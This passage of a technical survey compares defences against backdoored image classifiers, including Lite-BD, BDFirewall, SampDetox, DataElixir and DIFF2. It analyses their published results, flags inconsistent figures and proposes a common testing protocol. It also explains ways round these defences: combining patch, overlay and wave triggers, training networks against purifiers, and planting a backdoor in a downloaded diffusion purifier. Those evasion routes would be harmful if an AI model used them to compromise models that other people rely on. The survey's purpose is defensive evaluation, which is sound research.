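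Suitable images are also easier to get than Li and colleagues imply. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) presents a method for searching large image collections such as ImageNet for everyday objects that already appear beside the things a model has to classify. An attacker then only has to relabel those images. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model that follows written instructions, for example to put black sunglasses on a person, so an attacker can start from almost any photograph.

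Edited triggers, such as sunglasses added to a face, fall between a patch and green paint. A purifier could in principle remove the sunglasses, because the face without them is a sensible target for repair. But glasses drawn with the right lighting and perspective lack the sharp break that stage one learned from pasted squares and triangles. Abbasi and colleagues report that patch removal and simple input filtering often fail against triggers that fit natural patterns in the data. Li and colleagues did not test BDFirewall on such edited images.

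Detecting such a backdoor is no easier than removing it. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify a whole unrelated category, such as a group of CIFAR-100 classes, as one CIFAR-10 class. They scored detectors by adding the share of backdoored models caught to the share of clean models passed and subtracting 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. SCALE-UP scored at most 0.43 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and 0.50 on Imagenette. The test was harsh for SCALE-UP, which was built to judge single images, because Berta and colleagues had to run it without any images that set off the backdoor.

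Their own detector scored 0.86 on both and 1.00 on models trained to resist small perturbations. It compares the suspect model with 14 clean and 14 backdoored models that the inspector has trained. The inspector therefore needs the clean training data, the training recipe and the suspect model itself. A customer of a finished service normally has none of these.

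## Using the model's answers to decide whether another stage is needed

BDFirewall runs its stages in a fixed order on every image because Li and colleagues rule out queries to the classifier. Lite-BD, which Miah and Bi released in February 2026, queries the classifier after each stage and runs its second stage only if the first leaves the label unchanged.

### Choosing a first transformation

Miah and Bi began by comparing ten ways of altering an image, most of which then try to undo the change. They used 100 random CIFAR-10 images and copies with the trigger added for each of five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, SIG and BPP. The table gives the average fall in attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA), in percentage points.

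| Transformation | Fall in ASR | Fall in CA |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink to half size and enlarge | 83.6 | 38.4 |
| Blur and sharpen | 82.4 | 32.0 |
| Change the perspective | 68.8 | 9.2 |
| Crop and restore the size | 68.4 | 14.4 |
| Stretch elastically | 67.0 | 5.4 |
| JPEG compression | 48.4 | 13.6 |
| Median filter | 32.2 | 31.0 |
| Add noise and denoise | 27.2 | 17.6 |
| Shift the colours | −0.2 | 16.2 |
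| Rotate by 15° and back | −0.2 | 27.4 |

Shrinking and enlarging the image lowered ASR the most, but it beat blurring by only about six of the 500 triggered images. It also reduced accuracy on clean images the most, by seven times as much as elastic stretching. Part of its effect on ASR may simply come from damaging the image. Choosing it makes sense only if something better than ordinary enlargement can restore the lost detail.

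The poor result for noise is weak evidence about SampDetox, because Miah and Bi removed the noise with non-local means, an older method that averages similar parts of the image, whereas SampDetox uses a diffusion model.

### Stage one: shrinking the image and rebuilding it

Lite-BD picks a random scale $s$ between two limits, shrinks the image by bilinear interpolation $B$, and enlarges it with a super-resolution network $S$:

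$$x_1 = S\big(B(x, \lfloor sH\rfloor, \lfloor sW\rfloor)\big),$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width. A super-resolution network learns from pairs of small and large photographs to add the detail that the small one lacks. Miah and Bi tried two public ones: Real-ESRGAN, which enlarges four times, and SwinIR, which enlarges twice. At half scale, a 32×32 image becomes 16×16 and Real-ESRGAN returns 64×64, so the defender has to shrink the result again to fit the classifier.

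Like a diffusion model, the super-resolution network is meant not to rebuild the disturbed trigger. But it needs no pictures from the customer's task, and it runs once, while a diffusion model takes 20 or more steps.

Both ASR and poisoned accuracy (PA) rose with the scale $s$, so Miah and Bi recommend an intermediate value.

### Stage two: removing one ring of frequencies at a time

If $x_1$ gets the same label as the original image, Lite-BD searches for the trigger among the picture's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are broad waves that carry overall shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. For each colour channel, the transform is

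$$F(u,v) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\sum_{w=0}^{W-1} x_1(h,w)\,e^{-2\pi j\left(\frac{uh}{H}+\frac{vw}{W}\right)},$$

where $j$ is the square root of −1 and $u$ and $v$ count the waves down and across the image. Lite-BD moves the zero frequency to the centre $(u_c,v_c)$ and measures how far every other frequency lies from it, as a fraction of the distance from the centre to the corner. For a frequency $p$ steps down and $q$ steps across from the centre, this is

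$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\frac{p^2+q^2}{u_c^2+v_c^2}} .$$

It divides the frequencies into $n$ rings of equal width. The filter for ring $i$, which runs from $a_i$ to $b_i$, is

$$M_i(u,v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i \le d(u,v) \le b_i,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Multiplying $F$ by $M_i$ and reversing the transform gives a version of the picture without that ring. Lite-BD sends all $n$ versions to the classifier. This is similar to TRIM, which repaints one region at a time and looks for a changed label.

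If several versions change the label, Lite-BD keeps the one missing the highest-frequency ring, since losing fine texture usually harms a picture less than losing its shapes. It then sharpens the edges of that version and returns it without checking the label again.

### A SIG image in both stages

SIG shows why a second stage might help. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added the wave

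$$v(i,j) = \Delta\,\sin(2\pi jf/m)$$

to every row $i$ of an image $m$ pixels wide, where $j$ is now the column. On 32×32 traffic signs they used $\Delta = 20$ brightness levels and $f = 6$ waves across the image.

Suppose the ship photograph carries this wave and the classifier labels it "horse". Each wave is about 5.3 pixels long. Shrinking the image to half size averages neighbouring pairs of pixels, which leaves 83% of the wave's height. The shrunken image is 16 pixels wide, and six waves need only 12. The stripes therefore remain clear, and the super-resolution network will probably enlarge them with the ship. The label stays "horse", and the image goes on to stage two.

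A pure wave occupies two points of the Fourier transform, six steps to either side of the centre. Their distance from the centre, as a fraction of the distance to the corner, is $6/\sqrt{16^2+16^2}$, or about 0.27. With ten rings, both points fall in the third, which runs from 0.2 to 0.3. Removing that ring removes the whole wave, along with the ship's content at the ring's other 74 frequencies. The label should then change to "ship".

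Removing other rings can change the label too. Suppose removing the first ring, which contains most of the ship's outline, gives "bird", while removing the eighth gives "ship". Lite-BD uses the result from the higher ring, so it returns the version labelled "ship". But if removing the eighth ring had given "truck", Lite-BD would have returned that version by the same rule.

### The decision rule and its errors

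Write $y = f(x)$ for the original label, $x_{1,i}$ for $x_1$ without ring $i$, and $E$ for the sharpening. Let $C$ be the set of rings whose removal changes the label. Lite-BD returns

$$\begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } f(x_1)\neq y,\\ E(x_{1,k}),\; k=\max C & \text{if } f(x_1)=y \text{ and } C \text{ is not empty},\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule can wrongly flag a clean image as containing a trigger because its label changed, or accept an image with a trigger as clean because its label did not change.

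If the classifier originally labelled a clean image correctly, any change of label in stage one makes the answer wrong, and the sharpening in stage two could restore the right label only by luck. More rings mean more chances for this mistake. If each of ten removals had a 2% chance of changing a clean image's label, independently of the others, about 18% of clean images would change label at least once.

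A triggered image whose label never changes comes back exactly as it arrived, with the trigger in place.

Lite-BD can correctly suspect an image and still give it the wrong label, because it accepts any new label. On MobileNetV1, a small network, it cut SIG's ASR from 99.9% to 0.4%, but PA was only 26.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the triggered images had moved from the target label to another wrong one. An attacker who controls training could encourage this by training the classifier to label triggered images "truck" after they have been through the super-resolution network.

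Lite-BD's first gate returns the original image $x$ if it gets the same label as $x_1$, and returns $x_1$ otherwise. Either way, the customer gets the label of $x_1$, just as they would without the gate, so the gate doesn't protect clean accuracy. It does preserve the original picture when the labels match, which is useful only if a person or another program will look at it.

### Results on three datasets

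Miah and Bi tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and on German traffic signs. The averages were:

| Dataset | Defence | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 88.2% | 82.1% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lite-BD, SwinIR | 86.3% | 73.6% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ZIP | 87.9% | 51.2% | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SampDetox | 77.9% | 49.8% | 29.4% |
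| Fashion-MNIST | Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 73.4% | 64.2% | 11.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lite-BD, SwinIR | 79.3% | 59.9% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ZIP | 86.7% | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SampDetox | 84.3% | 71.3% | 23.3% |
| German traffic signs | Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 82.6% | 68.0% | 20.0% |
| German traffic signs | Lite-BD, SwinIR | 90.6% | 62.3% | 27.7% |
| German traffic signs | ZIP | 92.9% | 70.3% | 38.0% |
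| German traffic signs | SampDetox | 87.5% | 78.3% | 24.2% |

Without a defence, clean accuracy was about 93% on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN is clearly the best of these defences. On the other two datasets, it has the lowest attack success rate, but SampDetox recovers more true labels and damages fewer clean images. Miah and Bi point out that ZIP and SampDetox used diffusion models trained on the test datasets, while Lite-BD's networks were trained on unrelated images.

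Clean images did worst on Fashion-MNIST under BPP, where CA with Real-ESRGAN fell from 94.9% to 54.7%, although 79.5% of triggered images got their true label. The gates can explain this gap. BPP's trigger is fragile, so a triggered image's label usually changes to the true one after stage one, and Lite-BD stops there. A clean image normally keeps its label in stage one and then goes through the removal of every ring in stage two. If stage one preserves the content of both kinds of image about equally well, stage two lowered accuracy on clean images by around 25 points. WaNet on traffic signs shows the same pattern, with a CA of 61.3% and a PA of 71.6%.

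Some triggers still worked after both stages. The BadNets patch had an ASR of 54.4% on traffic signs. On the same dataset, the reported figures for LIRA, which trains a network to generate near-invisible triggers, are a PA of 80.4% and an ASR of 51.5%. These add up to almost 132%. Counting images of the target class as successful attacks would explain an excess of only a few points, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

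### Why stage one can spoil stage two

To see what each stage contributes, Miah and Bi ran the Real-ESRGAN version on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images per attack. The cells give PA and then ASR, in per cent:

| Attack | Stage one | Stage two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.9 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 98.2 | 92.1 / 1.7 |
| Blended | 84.1 / 3.8 | 14.2 / 84.2 | 84.5 / 1.4 |
| WaNet | 87.8 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 98.2 | 89.3 / 4.3 |
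| TrojanNN | 79.9 / 11.3 | 27.2 / 69.1 | 83.7 / 3.6 |
| Low Frequency | 7.5 / 94.4 | 68.9 / 21.1 | 74.8 / 11.1 |
| SIG | 4.4 / 95.3 | 63.2 / 3.2 | 48.4 / 22.6 |

Stage one alone handles most attacks, but stage two is essential against the two smooth whole-image overlays. Two stages work better than one except against SIG, where stage two alone left an attack success rate of 3.2% and adding stage one raised it to 22.6%.

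The likely cause is that when stage one fails, stage two filters the rebuilt image $x_1$ instead of the original. If the super-resolution network sharpens the crests of the wave, it adds new frequencies, for example at twelve waves per image, which would fall in the sixth of ten rings. Removing any single ring would then leave part of the trigger behind. Stopping too early can't be the cause, because stage one changed the label of only about one SIG image in twenty, and nearly all of those changes were correct.

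In the main CIFAR-10 test, SIG had an ASR of 35.6% with the Real-ESRGAN network and 1.1% with SwinIR. This fits the explanation, since some networks will distort the wave more than others.

Lite-BD could avoid the problem by sending the original image to stage two whenever stage one fails. A SIG image would then keep the target label only if both stages failed on the original, so the ASR should be no higher than 3.2%. The change might work less well against Low Frequency, where stage two did better on the rebuilt image than on the original. Filtering both versions would handle both attacks but take twice as many queries.

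However, the experiments may not always have followed the printed procedure. In the main test, Low Frequency has a PA of 89.3% and an ASR of 1.6% with either network. Identical results would be surprising if stage two had filtered the outputs of two different networks. These figures also differ from the 74.8% and 11.1% in the table above by far more than chance would explain in a sample of 1,000.

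### What the gate costs in queries and time

A fixed sequence such as SampDetox needs only the final prediction for each image. With ten rings, Lite-BD needs two predictions if stage one changes the label, 12 if neither stage does, and 13 if stage two succeeds and the customer wants the label of the sharpened image. The two-prediction case applies mainly to triggered images. A clean image has to go through every test before Lite-BD can pass it, so ordinary traffic needs about 12 times as many predictions as with no defence.

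On CIFAR-10, Miah and Bi report average running times per image of 0.05 seconds for Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN, 1.70 for ZIP and 6.17 for SampDetox. Lite-BD's time varies by attack, from 0.02 seconds for BadNets to 0.11 for SIG and 0.12 for Low Frequency. Clean images would not produce such differences, so the times must largely reflect triggered images. A clean image should take about as long as one with a Low Frequency trigger, which makes Lite-BD roughly 50 times faster than SampDetox in normal use, rather than the 123 times implied by the averages.

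The advantage also depends on how one runs SampDetox, since Yang and colleagues needed only half a second per image or less.

### A stricter gate

Lite-BD acts on a single changed label, but a gate can require more evidence. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes one for cleaning training sets. It adds noise to an image and removes the noise with a diffusion model, repeats this for several rounds, and classifies the pictures from the last steps of each round. If nearly all of them keep the original label, the image counts as clean. If a second label appears often enough, or if all the pictures get the same new label, the image counts as suspicious.

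Because repeated noise can also ruin a clean image and change its label, Zhou and colleagues add a second check. They group the suspicious images by original label and look for a label with unusually many of them, where the repaired versions of those images fall into many different classes. This should be the target label, and they correct only the images that have it. If the target is "horse", a clean image of a ship that the model labels "aeroplane" after noise is added keeps its original label. The check needs a large batch with many triggered images, so it doesn't work for a single image.

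Yu and colleagues applied DataElixir to incoming images and compared it with two defences that purify everything, SampDetox and their own SemPurify. These are averages over five attacks:

| Dataset | Defence | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (CA 89.4% undefended) | SampDetox | 78.1% | 74.5% | 0.9% |
| | DataElixir, gated | 88.6% | 68.9% | 1.3% |
| | SemPurify | 86.3% | 85.0% | 1.2% |
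| German traffic signs (98.1%) | SampDetox | 51.9% | 47.0% | 5.3% |
| | DataElixir, gated | 94.8% | 34.3% | 13.6% |
| | SemPurify | 90.8% | 85.8% | 2.4% |
| Imagenette (86.2%) | SampDetox | 85.7% | 59.1% | 29.4% |
| | DataElixir, gated | 86.3% | 55.7% | 34.4% |
| | SemPurify | 83.7% | 82.6% | 3.2% |

DataElixir, the gated defence, had the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets, unlike Lite-BD, so a gate can protect clean images if it doesn't react to every change of label. It also had the lowest PA on all three. Yu and colleagues attribute this to triggered images that the detector misses. That seems right for WaNet on traffic signs, where the ASR was 56.1% with DataElixir and 7.2% with SampDetox. But on average, about half of the triggered signs got a wrong label other than the target, which suggests poor repair rather than missed triggers. A gate that looks for the effects of diffusion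 also can't detect a trigger that diffusion doesn't disturb. On Imagenette, the ASR for Blended was still 96.7% with DataElixir and 97.7% with SampDetox.

This gate saves no time either, because deciding whether an image needs purifying requires purifying it first. DataElixir took 15.3 seconds per Imagenette image, SampDetox 12.2 and SemPurify 0.5.

The value of a gate depends largely on how rare attacks are. At the CIFAR-10 rates above, if ten of 10,000 images were triggered, DataElixir would label about 228 more clean images correctly than SemPurify, but one or two fewer triggered images. On those numbers, DataElixir would be the better choice for a photo-sorting service. For a face scanner that controls a door, the one or two extra failures could matter more than the 228 clean images, because an attacker chose each triggered image and may also have chosen the label the model gives it.

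## Why the same defence scores differently from paper to paper

Published results for the same purifier can point in opposite directions. SampDetox removes a BadNets patch from CIFAR-10 images almost every time in one paper and almost never in another. ZIP varies just as widely. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) each defence left:

| Tested by | Patch | Classifier | ShrinkPad | ZIP | SampDetox |
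|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3×3 | PreAct-ResNet18 | 8.42% | 7.17% | 2.11% |
| Li and colleagues | 3×3 | PreAct-ResNet18 | not tested | 81.10% | 14.12% |
| Miah and Bi | 6×6 | ResNet-18 | 49.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 3×3 | ResNet-50 | 7.42% | 5.56% | not tested |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 7×7 | ResNet-50 | 9.42% | 39.12% | not tested |

Chance can't explain gaps this large. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated their TRIM test on BadNets with five random seeds, the ASR had a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points.

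### Agreement on faint triggers, disagreement on the rest

Three of the papers tested SampDetox and ZIP on the same eight CIFAR-10 attacks. These are the ASRs in per cent:

| Attack | SampDetox: Yang and colleagues | SampDetox: Li and colleagues | SampDetox: Miah and Bi | ZIP: Yang and colleagues | ZIP: Li and colleagues | ZIP: Miah and Bi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.11 | 14.12 | 98.8 | 7.17 | 81.10 | 100 |
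| Label Consistent | 1.55 | 86.50 | 93.8 | 2.06 | 93.33 | 100 |
| TrojanNN | 1.86 | 72.95 | 5.4 | 7.10 | 88.69 | 4.7 |
| Blended | 1.96 | 54.34 | 6.3 | 8.72 | 29.30 | 6.4 |
| Low Frequency | 3.02 | 44.16 | 40.0 | 5.85 | 77.91 | 74.8 |
| SIG | 11.03 | 95.31 | 30.7 | 36.58 | 92.70 | 92.0 |
| WaNet | 5.59 | 2.47 | 5.4 | 8.36 | 32.20 | 5.4 |
| BPP | 6.15 | 1.76 | 4.4 | 7.20 | 3.39 | 4.7 |

All three groups agree on how SampDetox performs against the near-invisible triggers, WaNet and BPP, but they disagree about patches and overlays. The claim that light noise and repair defeat near-invisible triggers is therefore much more trustworthy than the claim that SampDetox handles all other triggers.

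Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment. Both used a 3×3 patch, the same type of classifier and a standard set of attacks from BackdoorBench. Li and colleagues also used the diffusion model that Yang and colleagues had published, with the default step counts. None of these shared settings can explain why one group measured 2.11% and the other 14.12%.

The two groups' results already differ after SampDetox's first 20 steps of noise and repair. Those steps alone left BadNets with an ASR of 6.61% in Yang and colleagues' test and 95.03% in Li and colleagues', and Blended with 1.86% and 53.14%. Li and colleagues' networks may have learned patch and overlay triggers in a way that withstands more noise. A higher-contrast patch, a heavier overlay or longer training could each have this effect, but neither group tested for it. Weaker noise is an unlikely reason, because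 the same steps worked better against WaNet in Li and colleagues' test, leaving an ASR of 1.35% instead of 5.60%.

Li and colleagues blame SampDetox's second stage, which is meant to find visible triggers and add strong noise to them. In the location maps they show, the marked area seldom matches the trigger. This fits their Blended result, where the full defence left an ASR of 54.34%, no better than the first stage alone. It fits their BadNets result less well, because most of the drop in ASR to 14.12% must have come from the second stage.

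### Causes that controlled tests make unlikely

The diffusion model's training data probably did not cause the differences between papers in SampDetox's ASR. When Yang and colleagues replaced their diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, the ASR rose only from 2.11% to 2.26% for BadNets and from 11.03% to 11.05% for SIG. On photographs of faces, the ImageNet model sharply lowered clean accuracy (CA) but still removed the BadNets triggers, with an ASR of only 1.57%.

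ZIP's results are harder to explain. Yang and colleagues ran it with their own CIFAR-10 model, while Li and colleagues used an OpenAI model and tiled 64 small images into each 256×256 input. CA fell by 3.9 points with the CIFAR-10 model and 16.6 with the OpenAI model, so the choice of model may well have affected accuracy. But Li and colleagues chose the OpenAI model because ZIP's designers recommend it, so that choice does not obviously explain an ASR of 81.10%.

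The classifier seems to matter more for some defences than for others. With SampDetox, Yang and colleagues measured a BadNets ASR of 2.42% on VGG-19 and 2.67% on ResNet-34, both close to their main result. Lite-BD's ASR ranged from 0.3% on DenseNet-121 to 17.5% on a vision transformer.

The poisoning rate made little difference to TRIM. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put triggers on 5% to 20% of the training images, and TRIM's ASR for BadNets stayed between 3.0% and 5.9%. SampDetox and ZIP may be more sensitive to the poisoning rate. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images for most attacks, but Miah and Bi don't give their rate.

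### Larger patches

Miah and Bi suspect that their 6×6 patch is large enough for the diffusion models in ZIP and SampDetox to redraw it. A 6×6 patch covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.9% for a 3×3 patch, so more of it may survive the noise or blur. But ShrinkPad, which has no diffusion model, still left an ASR of 49.5%, so redrawing can't be the whole explanation.

Geometry may explain ShrinkPad's result. Suppose it shrinks the image by four pixels, as in its original version, and the patch sits in the bottom right corner. A 3×3 patch then does not overlap its old position in 16 of the 25 possible placements. A 6×6 patch always overlaps its old position by at least 2×2 pixels, which may be enough to activate the backdoor.

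Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy provide the only direct comparison of patch sizes for these older defences. When they enlarged the trigger from 3×3 to 7×7, ZIP's ASR rose from 5.56% to 39.12% for BadNets and from 23.66% to 71.12% for the Physical attack, but fell from 88.20% to 81.56% for Label Consistent. ShrinkPad's ASR for BadNets rose by only two percentage points, which casts doubt on the geometric explanation.

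But their comparison changed more than the patch size. Before any defence, the BadNets classifier had a CA of 91.29% in the 3×3 test and 82.31% in the 7×7 test. ShrinkPad's CA was 70.37% in both, and TRIM's was 87.22% and 87.20%. TRIM would therefore have made the classifier almost five points more accurate on clean images in the 7×7 test, which is hard to believe because it only repaints parts of them. Some of these figures probably come from different networks.

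Image size adds another uncertainty. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy enlarge CIFAR-10 images to 224×224 pixels before looking for triggers, but they don't say whether they add a 3×3 patch before or after enlarging. A patch added before grows to 21×21 pixels, while one added after covers only nine of 50,176 pixels, so the two versions test a defence very differently.

### A possible coding error

In Miah and Bi's rerun against BadNets, SampDetox left an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8% and cut clean accuracy (CA) from 95.0% to 76.3%, while Yang and colleagues reported a CA loss of only 2.4 points. A change in the overall noise level would not normally leave ASR this high while cutting CA this much, since more noise usually lowers both.

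The noise map in SampDetox's printed algorithm is reversed, so code written from it would damage the clean parts of a picture and leave the patch intact. This could explain both results, but it is a guess, because Miah and Bi don't say whether they used the published code or wrote their own. It would not explain why ZIP and ShrinkPad also did badly against their patch.

Running times are also hard to compare. Miah and Bi's average for SampDetox was more than ten times what the other two groups measured, and their figures ranged from 4.79 seconds per image for WaNet to 11.96 for LIRA. SampDetox runs the same number of steps whatever the trigger, so much of that variation must come from the computer or how they ran the test.

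### Weak attacks and different ways of counting

A low ASR after a defence means less if the attack was already weak. In Miah and Bi's tests on German traffic signs, the Label Consistent attack succeeded only 48.0% of the time without a defence, and SIG 68.0%. SampDetox reduced the Label Consistent ASR to 12.9%, which is still more than a quarter of the original rate. ZIP left SIG at 69.7%, slightly above its rate without a defence.

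Weak attacks also make defences look more alike. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested an ImageNet-10 version of BadNets that sends each class to a different wrong class. Without a defence, this attack succeeded only 46.56% of the time, and TRIM, ZIP and ShrinkPad each reduced that to between 6% and 8%. The ordinary version succeeded 96.03% of the time without a defence, and between 5.98% and 13.23% of the time against the same three defences.

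Researchers also differ in which images they count when measuring poisoned accuracy (PA). Without a defence, Yang and colleagues reported a PA of 10.93% under Blended, while Li and colleagues reported 0.07%. Yang and colleagues probably include triggered images that truly belong to the target class, and Li and colleagues leave them out. On a ten-class dataset, this choice changes PA by about a point at most for a strong defence, but by as much as ten points for a weak one.

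Another of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's definitions can't match their figures. They define success for untargeted attacks as any wrong label. With TRIM running, they report an ASR of 2.32% and a CA of 76.15% for untargeted BadNets on CIFAR-10. By that definition, the classifier would label 97.68% of the triggered images correctly but only 76.15% of the clean ones, so they probably counted something narrower than any wrong label.

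### Several kinds of trigger in one image

Researchers nearly always put one kind of trigger in each test image. Yang and colleagues state this as an assumption of their study of noise and visibility. But an attacker who controls training could plant patch, overlay and warp backdoors in the same network and use all three triggers at once.

Even a defence that handles each trigger well would then do worse. BDFirewall left an ASR of 2.38% for BadNets, 4.01% for Blended and 2.77% for WaNet. If all three backdoors had the same target label and the defence's failures were independent, at least one trigger would survive in about 8.9% of images:

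$$1 - (1-0.0238)(1-0.0401)(1-0.0277) \approx 0.089 .$$

The real figure could be higher, because each stage would receive images unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the ship photograph has a faint Hello Kitty overlay and a patch in the corner. BDFirewall's first stage learned to fill holes in clean photographs, so it may fill the corner with plain water and leave the overlay everywhere else. The second stage then has to estimate an overlay that is missing from the corner. If its estimate includes the corner anyway, subtracting it leaves a faint negative of the pattern there.

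A combination of triggers could also defeat Lite-BD's rule for deciding when to stop. Suppose a patch makes the classifier answer "horse", a SIG wave makes it answer "truck", and it answers "horse" when both are present. Lite-BD's first stage usually removes a patch but rarely a SIG wave, so the label changes from "horse" to "truck". Lite-BD treats any new label as a success and skips the second stage, which might have removed the wave.

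The closest published test is Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's CIFAR-10 experiment with two triggers in separate places. ShrinkPad left an ASR of 38.50% with two triggers, compared with 7.42% with a single BadNets patch. ZIP left 19.80%, compared with 5.56%, and TRIM left nearly the same ASR in both cases, 3.45% and 3.30%. But both triggers occupied small regions, and TRIM looks for triggers of that kind, so the experiment gives no evidence about a patch combined with an overlay or a warp.

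### Small pictures

Most of these results come from images 32 pixels wide, and a defence that works on them may not work on larger ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, SampDetox had a PA of 71.90% for BadNets on CIFAR-10 but only 20.55% on Imagenette, at 160×160 pixels. Yang and colleagues found no such drop on Tiny ImageNet, where SampDetox's PA of 53.02% was close to its CA of 53.95%, but those images are only 64 pixels wide.

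Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested TRIM on Caltech-101, which contains photographs of about 300×200 pixels in 101 categories. TRIM cut the BadNets ASR from 88.42% to 1.31%. They did not include ZIP, SampDetox or ShrinkPad in this test.

### Attackers who know the defence

Yang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Miah and Bi all assume an attacker who has full control over training. Such an attacker could train the network to withstand a particular purifier, but only Yang and colleagues tested this.

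Training on noisy images did not make BadNets or WaNet triggers survive SampDetox, but this test covers only resistance to noise. An attacker could instead choose a trigger that the diffusion model redraws, or one that the location step misses.

An attacker could also train the network on purified images, so that it learns to respond to any consistent traces the purifier leaves. SampDetox, BDFirewall and Lite-BD probably all leave such traces.

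Li and colleagues varied the shape and strength of their triggers, but did not train a network against BDFirewall. Miah and Bi report no test of an attacker who knows Lite-BD, and none of the five questions Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set out to answer about TRIM covers such an attacker. Detector designers have been more thorough. The STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo papers all report attacks trained against their own detectors, and in each paper at least one attack sharply reduced detection.

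### A cleaning model with its own backdoor

Most purifiers also rely on a model that the defender downloads, and that model may be compromised too. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes DIFF2, an attack that plants a backdoor in the diffusion model instead of the classifier.

The attacker first finds a pattern that, mixed into almost any picture, makes several ordinary classifiers give a chosen wrong label. They then train the diffusion model to restore clean pictures normally but preserve this pattern wherever it appears, so it survives the cleaning step. The attack requires neither access to the victim's classifier nor a backdoor in it.

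DIFF2 reduced accuracy after cleaning by more than 80% on images with the pattern, but hardly affected how the diffusion model treated other images. A customer who tests a downloaded model on clean images and familiar attacks would therefore see nothing wrong.

Li, Pang and colleagues studied diffusion models that remove adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to fool a classifier that has no backdoor. They did not test the removal of backdoor triggers, but SampDetox and the last stage of BDFirewall work in the same way, by adding a little noise and denoising the result. The attack would be even easier for someone who had planted a backdoor in the classifier, because they would already have a pattern that fools it and would only need to train the diffusion model to preserve that pattern.

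People download diffusion models because training one takes a lot of computing. Li, Pang and colleagues cite a model for bedroom photographs that took more than two weeks to train on eight graphics cards. Fine-tuning a trustworthy model on one's own pictures takes less computing but is not necessarily safe, because one version of DIFF2 poisons the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning to customers who have no suitable diffusion model, so those customers need to know where their pictures come from.

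Other purifiers also depend on outside models. Lite-BD uses a downloaded super-resolution network, BDMAE uses a downloaded autoencoder, and TRIM uses a downloaded segmentation model and image generator. The DIFF2 attack was built for diffusion models, so its success doesn't show that it would work on these other models.

### A test that would make the results comparable

Yang and colleagues could exchange backdoored BadNets networks with Li and colleagues to find the source of much of the disagreement. Each group would run its own SampDetox code on the other's network. If the ASR stayed near 2% on one network and 14% on the other with either group's code, the difference would come from the networks. If it depended on whose code was used, the groups would have to compare their implementations.

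For new papers, a common protocol could work as follows:

1. Publish the backdoored networks and the triggered images, and run every defence on the same files. State the poisoning rate, the trigger's exact pattern and position, and whether it goes on before or after resizing.
2. Before rerunning someone else's defence on a new attack, reproduce one result from its original paper. If that fails, report the failure and contact the designers.
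3. Fix one setting for each defence and use it on every attack. Choose it on attacks that are not in the final test, and name the diffusion model and its training data.
4. Leave images of the target class out of both PA and ASR. Report CA, PA and ASR before and after the defence, and set aside any attack that succeeds less than 90% of the time without one.
5. Change one thing at a time. For patch size, that means patches covering about 1%, 3.5% and 5% of the picture, with the same pattern, classifier and training recipe, on both small and large photographs.
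6. Combine a patch, an overlay and a warp in pairs and then all together, once with a shared target label and once with different ones.
7. Let an attacker train against each defence, including on its purified images, and report the best attack found.
8. Repeat the whole procedure with several newly trained networks, since rerunning a defence on one network can't show how much the network itself matters.

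## Comparison with defences that can open the model

The owner of a model, or a customer who downloads it, can read its weights, follow an image through its layers and change the model. This extra access often helps, but some white-box defences fail against attacks that a simple black-box method stops.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Neural Cleanse, a white-box tool from 2019, searches for a small trigger patch for each class, as B3D does, but uses the model's gradients instead of queries. The search is slow when there are many classes. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a search time of more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

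They tested Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. It caught every backdoored digit classifier, but only 53% of the backdoored models for CIFAR-10, 54% for German traffic signs and 70% for Tiny ImageNet. It wrongly flagged 13.8% of the clean models. The paper reports a total detection rate of 45.33%, but the separate results work out to about 58%. Most of the missed attacks used triggers other than patches. Abbasi and colleagues likewise say that trigger reconstruction works on reusable patches but struggles with triggers made for each image and with backdoors written directly into the weights.

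DFBScanner, the tool that Yu, Fang and colleagues propose, reads only the model's last layer. This layer turns the features $f(x)$ of an image into a score for each class $i$:

$$z_i = w_i^\top f(x) + b_i .$$

On a triggered image, the target class must outscore every other class. Training often achieves this by raising the target's weights $w_t$ or its constant $b_t$, which leaves traces in the last layer. DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics of these numbers and compares them with those of clean models. It caught 97.2% of the backdoored models, with false alarms on 0.95% of the clean ones, and took about a millisecond per model. On a larger set with 382 clean models, false alarms rose to 4.2%.

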